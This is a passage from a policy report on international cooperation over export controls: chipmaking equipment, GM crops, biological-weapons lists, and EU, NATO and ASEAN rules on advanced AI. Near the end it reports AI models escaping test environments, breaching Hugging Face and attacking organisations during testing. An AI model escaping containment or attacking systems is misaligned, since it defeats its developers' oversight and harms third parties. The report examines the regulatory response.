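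The Dutch government acted alone for several reasons. Schreinemacher wanted the technology under supervision "with the greatest of speed", as quoted in IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China*. New Wassenaar controls needed Russia's agreement, and the EU's common list then followed what the international bodies had agreed. EU law, however, lets a member state control extra items on grounds of public security without asking the other 26. The measure also concerned technologies in which the Netherlands has a "unique and leading position", so most other member states had little to control and little reason to join in angering China. Schreinemacher still preferred wider controls and planned to propose them in the multilateral bodies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

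Dutch officials later extended the measure twice. The first extension, in September 2024, shows how American pressure worked. A year earlier, Washington had applied its own licence rules to some shipments of two older ASML machines. Once the Netherlands put those models on its own list, ASML applied to The Hague for the licences instead, so matching American policy let the Dutch government keep the licensing decisions. In December 2024, the United States excluded 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from certain new licence requirements on chipmaking equipment, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) records. The second Dutch extension, in January 2025, covered only "a very limited number of technologies and goods", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025).

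### A deadline from Congress

This arrangement is now under strain. On 13 April 2026 four US senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would direct American officials to ask allied countries that produce key chipmaking equipment to block its sale to China and other "countries of concern", and to refuse licences for sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Allies would also have to stop servicing machines there. If an ally had not complied after 150 days and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to that ally's equipment. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking concrete steps to comply.

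The bill covers foreign equipment with any American content. That very likely includes ASML's machines, since its subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. An ally could get the American rules lifted by adopting controls with the same practical effect, and Washington could reimpose them if the ally later weakened its controls. The senators describe a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best route, but they set aside no money for incentives and only require officials to assess them.

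The main dispute is over deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print chips through a thin layer of water and are a generation older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Netherlands already requires licences for some of them. The proposed MATCH Act would cover all of them, as well as repairs. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

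Supporters say the present gap hurts American firms, since Dutch and Japanese competitors can still sell and service tools that contain American technology. The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American territory, which a spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

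In the five-state example, a crisis made a reluctant state more flexible by making its fallback worse. The bill would deliberately do the same to the Netherlands. If Dutch ministers refused to adopt the controls, Washington would restrict ASML anyway, so they might as well adopt them and keep the licensing in The Hague, as they did in 2024. But the threat also makes agreement harder at home, because a minister who has publicly refused to take orders from Washington has fewer deals to bring back to parliament. Putnam's theory suggests that the two effects may roughly offset each other.

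European governments have resisted this kind of pressure before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European firms supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies' contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Dutch are now working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and if the bill passes they would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

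By early December 2026 the MATCH Act had not become law, and its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), though the report did not name the MATCH Act among them. The Dutch parliament had just written to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they are meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

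### Why ASEAN has no common list

No ASEAN country belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and ASEAN has no control list of its own. Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand have national laws on sensitive exports, and Singapore's controls closely resemble the Wassenaar lists. Several other members have no comparable system.

Rivalry between exporters, which led COCOM's members to cooperate, is a weaker problem in ASEAN because most of its states buy advanced equipment instead of making it. Their companies assemble chips and servers, and their ports handle other countries' goods, so the main risk is that a controlled item passes through on its way to someone else. A government with stricter controls than its neighbours would lose port traffic and factory investment to them.

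ASEAN members also trade heavily with both China and the United States. China would see a shared list based on American or Wassenaar controls as taking sides, and any one of the eleven members could block it. The others could not use the ASEAN Minus X formula to go ahead without that member, because using the formula also requires everyone's consent.

Governments have therefore responded to outside pressure separately. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips. Japan's trade ministry has suggested closer cooperation on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. This would cover the most important ports, but goods could still travel through a neighbouring state outside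 the arrangement.

### Do controls work without everyone?

The clearest success in restricting exports involves a single supplier. In 2018 China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The United States lobbied the Dutch government to refuse the export licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. No other company sold them, so the control needed only the Dutch government's consent. Agreement among three governments is harder, and each additional producing country can profit by staying out of the agreement.

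Partial controls on the older DUV machines did less. Dutch ministers announced the rules six months before they took effect, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose sharply in 2023. That August Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made, apparently on DUV machines. The controls did not prevent the production of such chips, though they may have made them more expensive and harder to produce in large numbers.

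ASML's results show little sign that the existing rules have severely damaged it. China accounted for nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and ASML expected about 20% in 2026, yet it reported record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Demand for AI chips explains the record, so it is weak evidence of what ASML would have earned without controls. A ban on all immersion machines and servicing would also cost ASML far more than the current rules do.

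ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits will push Chinese rivals to build their own machines sooner. ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, but the MATCH Act's drafters partly accept the point. Apart from a list of items it covers automatically, the bill applies only to equipment that no country of concern can make at comparable quality and in volumes that meet 75% of those countries' demand. Once China can supply itself, controls reduce exporters' sales without depriving China of equipment.

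Evidence on evasion is stronger for Russia. More than 38 countries joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia after 2022, but Western components have still turned up in Russian weapons, often after passing through traders in third countries. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. An ordinary microchip fits in a suitcase and can pass through any of the countries with weak oversight. A lithography machine is far easier to track because it is the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and repair it.

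The quantum controls of 2024 are too recent to judge, and few customers buy quantum computers. To assess the controls, researchers would need records of refused licences and of what the refused buyers did next, and governments rarely publish either.

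## How have governments settled their disputes over biotechnology?

Governments have argued about two separate issues in biotechnology. The first is whether farmers should grow, and people should eat, genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. The second is how to keep dangerous microbes, and the means of making them, away from anyone who might use them as weapons. The EU let its members make their own decisions about GM crops, and most of the leading crop exporters stayed out of the global treaty. To help prevent the spread of biological weapons, more than 40 governments keep the same control lists, although none of them has to accept foreign inspectors.

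### Votes without a result

Under a 2003 EU regulation, a company needs EU-wide permission to sell GM food or animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, assesses the risks, and the Commission drafts a decision. National officials vote on the draft by qualified majority, first in a standing committee and, if that doesn't settle the matter, in an appeal committee. The Commission adopts the draft if a qualified majority supports it and cannot adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. If neither side has a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission must decide alone. Applications to grow GM crops go through similar votes.

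From 2003 to April 2015, every vote on a GM product ended in "no opinion", according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). The last time governments had agreed to let farmers grow a GM crop was in 1998.

| Year | Crop for cultivation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
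| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| 2009 | 1507 and Bt11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| 2014 | 1507 maize (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |

Nineteen of the 28 EU governments opposed the genetically modified maize 1507 in 2014, but they had too few votes to reject it under the weighted voting system the Council used at the time.

The Commission could not leave such an application unanswered. The law bans a GM product until the EU authorises it, and the Commission interprets the case law as entitling applicants to an answer within a reasonable time. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had failed to act on a 2001 application for 1507 maize. That ruling led to the 2014 vote.

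The deadlock over GM feed probably suited many governments. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60% of the plant protein it needed, mostly soya, and 90% of the imports came from countries where about nine-tenths of the soya was GM. A minister could vote against a product and tell voters so, while the Commission still approved the feed that the country's livestock farmers were buying. In the terms of the five-state example, the fallback was a Commission decision, which many opponents could accept.

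Nine governments banned the growing of MON810 maize in their own countries under a safeguard clause that requires scientific evidence of a serious risk. The Commission, however, believed that opponents of GM products mostly had concerns other than safety.

### Letting each country decide what it grows

The EU solved part of the problem by no longer asking governments to give scientific reasons. *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) gives a government two ways to keep a GM crop out of its fields even if the EU approves it. While an application is pending, the government can ask the company to leave out all or part of its territory, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company objects in time. After approval, it can pass its own ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects or the cost of keeping GM crops separate from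 others. It must send the Commission a draft of the ban at least 75 days in advance.

Governments may not use these powers to reopen EFSA's risk assessment or to stop imports of the harvested crop. The directive treats cultivation as a local question because it affects land and landscape, but leaves decisions about product sales to the EU because goods move freely among its members.

By the deadline of 3 October 2015, 19 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude all or part of their territory (Agence Europe, *Nineteen countries aim to ban EU-authorised GMOs*, 2015). Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Germany asked companies to exclude the whole country from all pending applications, and none objected, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from BVL, the German authority responsible.

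The opt-out changed little in practice. Only five countries were growing GM maize, and none of them opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). Spain had 92% of the GM maize area in 2013. The opt-out gave a legal basis to choices governments had already made, and it worked because maize grown in Spain has almost no effect on farmers in Austria. Pollen can cross borders, so under the directive, governments that allow GM crops must pay attention to contamination in neighbouring countries that ban them.

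The Commission then proposed the same freedom for GM food and feed. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in October 2015 by 619 votes to 58, according to its *Possibility for the Member States to restrict or prohibit the use*. Agence Europe's *Parliament rejects draft on use of imported GMO for food* (2015) reports that members feared national bans would break up the single market. A country that banned GM soya would have had to stop lorries at its borders or let neighbours with cheaper feed undercut its farmers.

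The directive's drafters had also expected the opt-out to make EU approvals easier, because a government that could ban a crop from its own fields would have less reason to block it for others. Approvals did not get easier, and when officials voted in 2017 on allowing GM maize to be grown, they again failed to reach a majority for or against.

### Gene-edited plants and a majority of 1.59 points

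Gene editing raised the question again. It changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants made by such methods fell under the GM rules. In July 2023 the Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with what the EU calls new genomic techniques (NGTs).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The test limits the size and number of genetic changes, and allows more changes in plants that carry more copies of the genome. A plant that passes needs no GM risk assessment or authorisation, and only its seed and other planting material must carry a label. All other plants made with these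 techniques are in category 2, where the GM rules still apply with some adjustments and governments can still ban cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide always go into category 2.

The governments disagreed mainly over patents. Parliament wanted to ban patents on all NGT plants, and some governments shared its fear that large seed companies would use patents to shut out small breeders. Six member states still formally opposed the Council's negotiating position in December 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *April 2025 Update on Regulation of New Genomic Techniques in the EU* (2025). Poland, a long-standing opponent of such patents, took over the Council's rotating presidency the next month and had to find a compromise. Its 8% of the vote could also decide the outcome, as ARC2020's *Poland backtracks on patents in efforts to push ahead with EU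 plans* notes.

Poland first suggested a national opt-out for category 1 plants. Several delegations replied that this would not solve the patent problem, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States could move closer to a compromise*. An opt-out would also have been very hard to enforce, because laboratories cannot distinguish some edited plants from conventional ones with the same DNA. Poland turned to rules on transparency and licensing instead, and in March 2025 the governments agreed on a position.

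The Council and Parliament reached their final bargain that December. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2025) shows what each side gave up. Parliament dropped the patent ban in return for a voluntary code of conduct for patent holders, which the Commission will oversee and can follow with proposals for binding rules. Parliament also gave up its demands to label category 1 products all the way to the consumer and to end national opt-outs for category 2. The Council agreed to keep insecticide-producing plants under the stricter rules.

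On 21 April 2026, 18 governments representing 66.59% of the EU's population voted for the text, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), an article on a French site critical of GM crops. The threshold was 65%, so losing any supporting country with more than about seven million people would have defeated it. France, which has about 15% of the population, had changed sides in December. Its government cited the Commission's promise to ensure that the compromise was carried out, and the Commission listed such undertakings, mostly about small seed companies, in the Council's minutes. The Commission conceded little by doing so, since most of the undertakings repeated what was already in the text.

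Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the Council's position on plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), while Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained. Five of the six opponents gave their reasons in the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the Council's position at first reading* (2026). Croatia wanted the right to ban all NGT plants on its territory. Hungary objected that the categories are based on how much of a plant's DNA has changed rather than on its new traits. That objection is fair, since two plants with the same number of edits can differ greatly, but it also applies to conventionally bred plants, which farmers already grow without this kind of assessment.

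Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules cover all these plants. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules on how companies prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

### The Cartagena bargain

Austria also objected that exempting category 1 plants from risk assessment breaks the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Governments adopted this treaty in Montreal in January 2000. It covers trade in living modified organisms, meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. It is debatable whether an edited plant that could have arisen in nature has a "new combination".

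Governments negotiated the protocol mostly in blocs based on what they sold and bought, and the EU was only one of them.

| Group | Members | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States, Uruguay | Keep grain exports free of new consent rules |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including China | Require consent for all GM imports; make exporters liable for damage |
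| European Union | Its 15 members at the time | Let importers refuse a product while the science is uncertain |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland; later New Zealand and Singapore | Find a text that the others could accept |

A fifth group represented Central and Eastern Europe. The talks were supposed to end in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the Miami Group rejected the draft, mainly because of how it dealt with grain. Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, then had spokespeople for each group talk at one table in front of the other delegates, first in Vienna and then in Montreal. The negotiators now had five positions to reconcile instead of well over a hundred, and they finished within a year.

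Governments settled the dispute over grain by regulating it separately from seed. A company that wants to ship a GM seed to a country for planting must first get that country's consent, under a procedure called advance informed agreement. The exporter, or its government, notifies the importing country in writing. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide on the basis of a risk assessment. It can approve the seed, refuse it or ask for more information. Failing to reply does not count as consent, whereas under NATO's silence procedure it does. The consent requirement applies only to the first shipment of a given organism.

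Bulk commodities, meaning grain and beans for food, feed or processing, need no such consent. A country that approves a GM crop for its own market must report this within 15 days to a shared online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Importing countries can apply their own laws, and a developing country without a relevant law can announce that it will assess the crop before the first import. The shipping papers must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms and is not for planting.

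The exporters cared most about the rules for grain, because nearly all the money was in it. Farmers' harvests mix in silos and ships, so tracking each variety would have been expensive. The Miami Group also had a good fallback, since its members could still sell grain under world trade rules if there was no protocol. Its conduct fits Fearon's model of holding out well. The EU won wording that lets a country refuse an import even when the science is uncertain. Developing countries got the consent procedure for seed and a promise of later talks on liability, which produced a supplementary agreement in 2010.

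The weak point is that grain is also seed, so a farmer can plant kernels meant for milling, regardless of the shipping papers. In 2001 researchers reported GM genes in traditional maize in Oaxaca, Mexico. Planting GM maize was illegal there, and imported grain was the most likely source. Later surveys gave conflicting results on how far the genes had spread.

The lighter rule for grain did not persuade most of the exporters to join. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but of the six Miami Group countries only Uruguay has ratified it. The United States helped to write the rules but could not join, because it has never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Brazil, a large exporter of GM soya, did join.

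Staying out of the Cartagena Protocol also helped in a trade dispute. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving biotech products in 1998. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that national bans in six member states broke trade rules. The panel did not apply the protocol, because not all the countries in the case were parties to it.

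Even so, the exporters' absence has done less damage than it would if every country's safety depended on the least careful one. An importing country can check a cargo at its own port and refuse it under its own law, even if the exporter's government has signed no agreement.

### One list for dangerous microbes

Governments that want to stop the spread of biological weapons cannot rely on importers in this way, because the importer may want the weapons. In the 1980s an American culture collection shipped anthrax bacteria to Iraq under US government export licences.

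In 1984, UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iran and Iraq. Australia proposed that exporters coordinate, and 15 governments and the European Commission met in Brussels in 1985. They found that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from ordinary chemical companies. The group became known as the Australia Group and began covering biological items in the early 1990s. It now has 43 members, including the EU.

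The Australia Group's members keep common control lists of human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and equipment such as large fermenters. The lists also cover genetic material linked to a listed microbe's ability to cause disease, and machines that make long strands of DNA. Members adopt changes by consensus, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia and China don't belong to the Australia Group, so they can't veto an update.

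Each member makes four political commitments, none of which is a treaty duty. It requires a licence to export any listed item and refuses one if it believes the item would go into a weapon. It tells the other members about refusals. It consults any member that has refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. It also controls unlisted items when an exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that they are meant for weapons. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions. The EU goes further by copying the lists into its binding export control regulation.

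The duty to consult makes it harder for a rival supplier to fill an order that another government has refused. It goes further than the Wassenaar Arrangement, which provides for notice only after the sale. Governments accept the duty more easily in biotechnology because exporters lose few sales to refusals. Licensed laboratories and drug makers can still get their cultures and fermenters.

Developing countries long complained that the Australia Group was a cartel that denied them medical technology, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 entitles them to exchange for peaceful purposes. India was among the critics, but it tightened its own export controls and joined the group in 2018. China adopted a similar list of export controls in 2002 without joining.

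### Orders for synthetic DNA

Governments designed export lists for things that someone has to ship, such as a vial of bacteria, but companies now make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail from a German company for about $100,000.

Suppliers can reduce this risk by comparing each order with the known sequences of dangerous microbes and, if there is a match, finding out who the customer is and why they want it. Members of an industry consortium have voluntarily screened orders this way since 2009. A supplier that does not screen saves money and may attract customers who do not want to be questioned, so companies that screen have an interest in a rule that binds everyone.

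The Commission included rules on screening DNA orders in the European Biotech Act, which it proposed in December 2025. Companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders for sequences of concern, check that the buyer has a legitimate need and report suspicious requests. The duties would extend to sellers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Member states would have to name authorities to inspect companies and impose penalties. The proposal is not binding unless Parliament and the Council both approve it.

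In 2024 the United States instead told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy. A buyer can still look for a company in a country with no rule, or split a sequence among several suppliers so that no single order looks dangerous. Screening is therefore much closer to a weakest-link problem than GM maize is, and an EU law would only partly protect Europeans.

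### What NATO's strategy adds

NATO has taken up the same technologies as a military matter. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), its leaders included biotechnology and human enhancement (improving soldiers' physical or mental abilities) in a 2019 roadmap for new technologies. In April 2024, the alliance published a summary of its first strategy on the subject.

Like NATO's wider technology policy, the strategy aims to help allies adopt new technologies and to protect them from hostile uses. Allies also accept principles of responsible use, including respect for international law. They have not promised to spend a given sum, adopt or renounce a given technology, or open their laboratories to one another. The prohibition on biological weapons comes from the 1972 convention, which already binds the allies. In practice, the strategy gives defence ministries with very different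 medical and ethical rules a shared vocabulary before any of them deploys something the others object to.

### ASEAN's guidelines

In October 1999, three months before governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, ASEAN's agriculture ministers endorsed guidelines on assessing the risks of GM crops. The guidelines describe how a national committee of scientists should examine each application case by case and what information the applicant should supply. They are voluntary, and each government decides whether to approve a crop, so one member's approval has no effect in another.

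Members have used that freedom in very different ways. The Philippines approved GM maize in 2002 and has one of the region's most developed regulatory systems. In 2024, however, a court there revoked the permits for an insect-resistant GM aubergine and for GM "golden" rice, which is enriched with a source of vitamin A. Vietnam has let farmers grow GM maize since 2015. Thailand does not allow commercial planting but imports GM soya for feed. Singapore, which has hardly any farmland, regulates imports and research. Unlike most ASEAN members, it has not joined the Cartagena Protocol.

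The variation reflects both what governments want and what they can do. Indonesia allowed GM cotton in South Sulawesi in 2001. Monsanto, the American company behind it, later admitted that a $50,000 bribe had gone to an Indonesian official to get a requirement for an environmental study removed. A common guideline on risk assessment does little good where companies can bribe officials to waive the assessment. The guidelines also don't provide an equivalent of EFSA, which carries out a single assessment for rich and poor EU members alike. A similar regional body would most help members with few scientists, without requiring any government to approve a crop.

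### Why did the weapons controls spread further?

One explanation is that the Australia Group's members agree about the aim. None of them wants terrorists to get anthrax, whereas European governments disagree about whether GM food is a danger, a benefit or a threat to small farms. More evidence cannot settle this, because much of the disagreement is not about safety.

Spillovers also affect whether governments can tolerate exceptions. Neighbours can accept a country's decision to opt out of growing GM maize because it barely affects them. But if a country sells pathogens to anyone, it endangers all the others, so they have good reason to press it to join.

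The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit either explanation. Its parties all want to prevent germ warfare, and an outbreak from a secret programme could cross any border. Yet the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose business secrets and defence research. The talks, which worked by consensus, then collapsed.

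A shared danger gave governments a reason to want both the Australia Group and the protocol, but they accepted only the Australia Group, which left control with them. Its members check their own exporters and make the final decision on each licence. The protocol would have sent foreign officials into their companies and military laboratories. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the wide agreement on export lists is partly a sign that the cooperation is shallow.

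The 2026 regulation on gene-edited plants is an exception among the farming disputes, because governments that oppose category 1 plants cannot opt out of allowing them. Other governments could outvote them in the Council. Under the old GM rules, neither side had a qualified majority, and an opt-out was the most that both would accept. The voting rule therefore explains some of the apparent difference between food and security, since the EU can impose a common rule on Austria but nobody could impose inspections on the United States.

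## What have the EU, NATO and ASEAN agreed about advanced AI?

The EU has a binding law on the most capable AI models. NATO has principles for how its members' armed forces use AI, and ASEAN has voluntary guides, mostly for companies. The three barely overlap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, NATO's principles apply only to defence, and ASEAN's guides don't cover military uses.

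### The bargain over general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI according to how it is used, with strict rules for uses such as sorting job applicants and hardly any for spam filters. The Council agreed unanimously on its negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

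OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before the Council's decision. The model behind it could write code, translate and answer medical questions, so it did not fit a law organised around specific uses. Negotiators called such systems foundation models or general-purpose models. Parliament wanted to put duties directly on the companies that build them.

France objected in the autumn of 2023, and Germany and Italy joined it. That November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Governments would add penalties only after companies had systematically broken the codes and officials had analysed the failures, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration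 of war".

France and Germany each had a young company building foundation models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both had lobbied against strict rules. But France, Germany and Italy wanted the same light rules for large and small providers rather than an exemption for small firms, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. They feared that customers would trust a European provider less if only its big American rivals had to follow the code.

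Under the EU's voting rules, the three governments needed a fourth to block the law. They also had reason to settle, because they had already accepted most of the rest of the Act, and a law not passed by spring would have gone to a new Parliament after the June 2024 elections.

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to split general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release their models openly are excused from some of the paperwork. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

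A model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in the upper tier.

The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) names four models available in the EU by July 2024 that exceeded the compute threshold or probably did: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and two from Inflection. All three companies are American. Although France and Germany had lost the argument about penalties, the heaviest duties at first fell mostly on their companies' competitors.

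That advantage shrinks over time because the threshold is fixed. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of whether governments can verify limits on computing. At that pace, training a leading model takes 64 times as much computation after three years, and mid-sized developers can cross a threshold that only the largest companies once reached. The study cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The Commission may change the figure, but the Act sets no formula for doing so. A higher threshold would ease the burden on smaller companies, including European ones, but would no longer cover models at least as powerful as those that worried the negotiators in 2023.

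All 27 EU governments approved the text of the AI Act in February 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### The code of practice

France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding duties, but the code became a way of meeting those duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies with upper-tier models.

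Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signatories can show compliance by following it, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list.

Meta declined to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company appeared on the first list of signatories.

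A company that refuses to sign the EU's code still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. The code is therefore closer to a safe harbour, a set of steps that a regulator accepts as compliance, than to voluntary norms such as ASEAN's on cyber, which have no such law behind them. The absence of Chinese signatories matters less than it would in a purely voluntary scheme, though the Commission may find it harder to get documents from a company with no staff in Europe.

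### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. No government can veto a fine, whereas any one of them can block the addition of a name to the cyber sanctions list.

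The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, began enforcement with a team of only 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Commission has also agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European companies compete, according to the same article.

The office's first big case arose from events in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and could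 open formal investigations that month or in January.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Act's preamble gives that argument some support, because it states that providers of upper-tier models should manage risks over a model's whole life. But the 2023 bargain was mainly about models that companies sell in Europe, and these models caused damage before anyone had bought them. If the research exemption covers such cases, the EU's binding rules don't cover some of the danger from testing the most capable models.

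### Does the EU have a foreign policy on frontier AI?

The AI Act regulates companies' activities in Europe but does not set the positions that foreign ministers defend abroad. The Council of the EU does not appear to have adopted a position on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). In 2024 it authorised the EU to sign the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but it used its powers to conclude international agreements rather than the CFSP.

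The gap showed in 2026 over access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional skill at finding security flaws. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states all demanded access, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commission handled the talks, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU's one "clear line" was that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and several European governments joined in their own names, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports.

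EU governments must follow the Union's common positions, but without one on frontier AI, each can take its own line at the UN or in Washington. This has probably done little harm where the Commission can rely on its powers over the single market and trade. Those powers are much weaker when the United States restricts a model on national security grounds. A foreign-policy decision would need the consent of all 27 governments, which depend on American technology to different degrees.

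### NATO's principles for military AI

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most concrete of these, means that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and disengage it or switch it off.

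In July 2024 NATO published a revised AI strategy. It keeps the six principles, responds to the wide spread of generative AI since 2021, and describes frontier models as a new kind of technology with its own risks. The allies also agreed to work on shared ways of testing AI, using test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting new defence technology. Allied facilities are supposed to be able to check whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles.

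Neither strategy specifies what happens if an ally ignores a principle. Each defence ministry decides what counts as reliable or sufficiently explainable, and it doesn't have to show its tests to the others. The principles don't cover how a private company should train or release a model, which is the main subject of the EU's rules.

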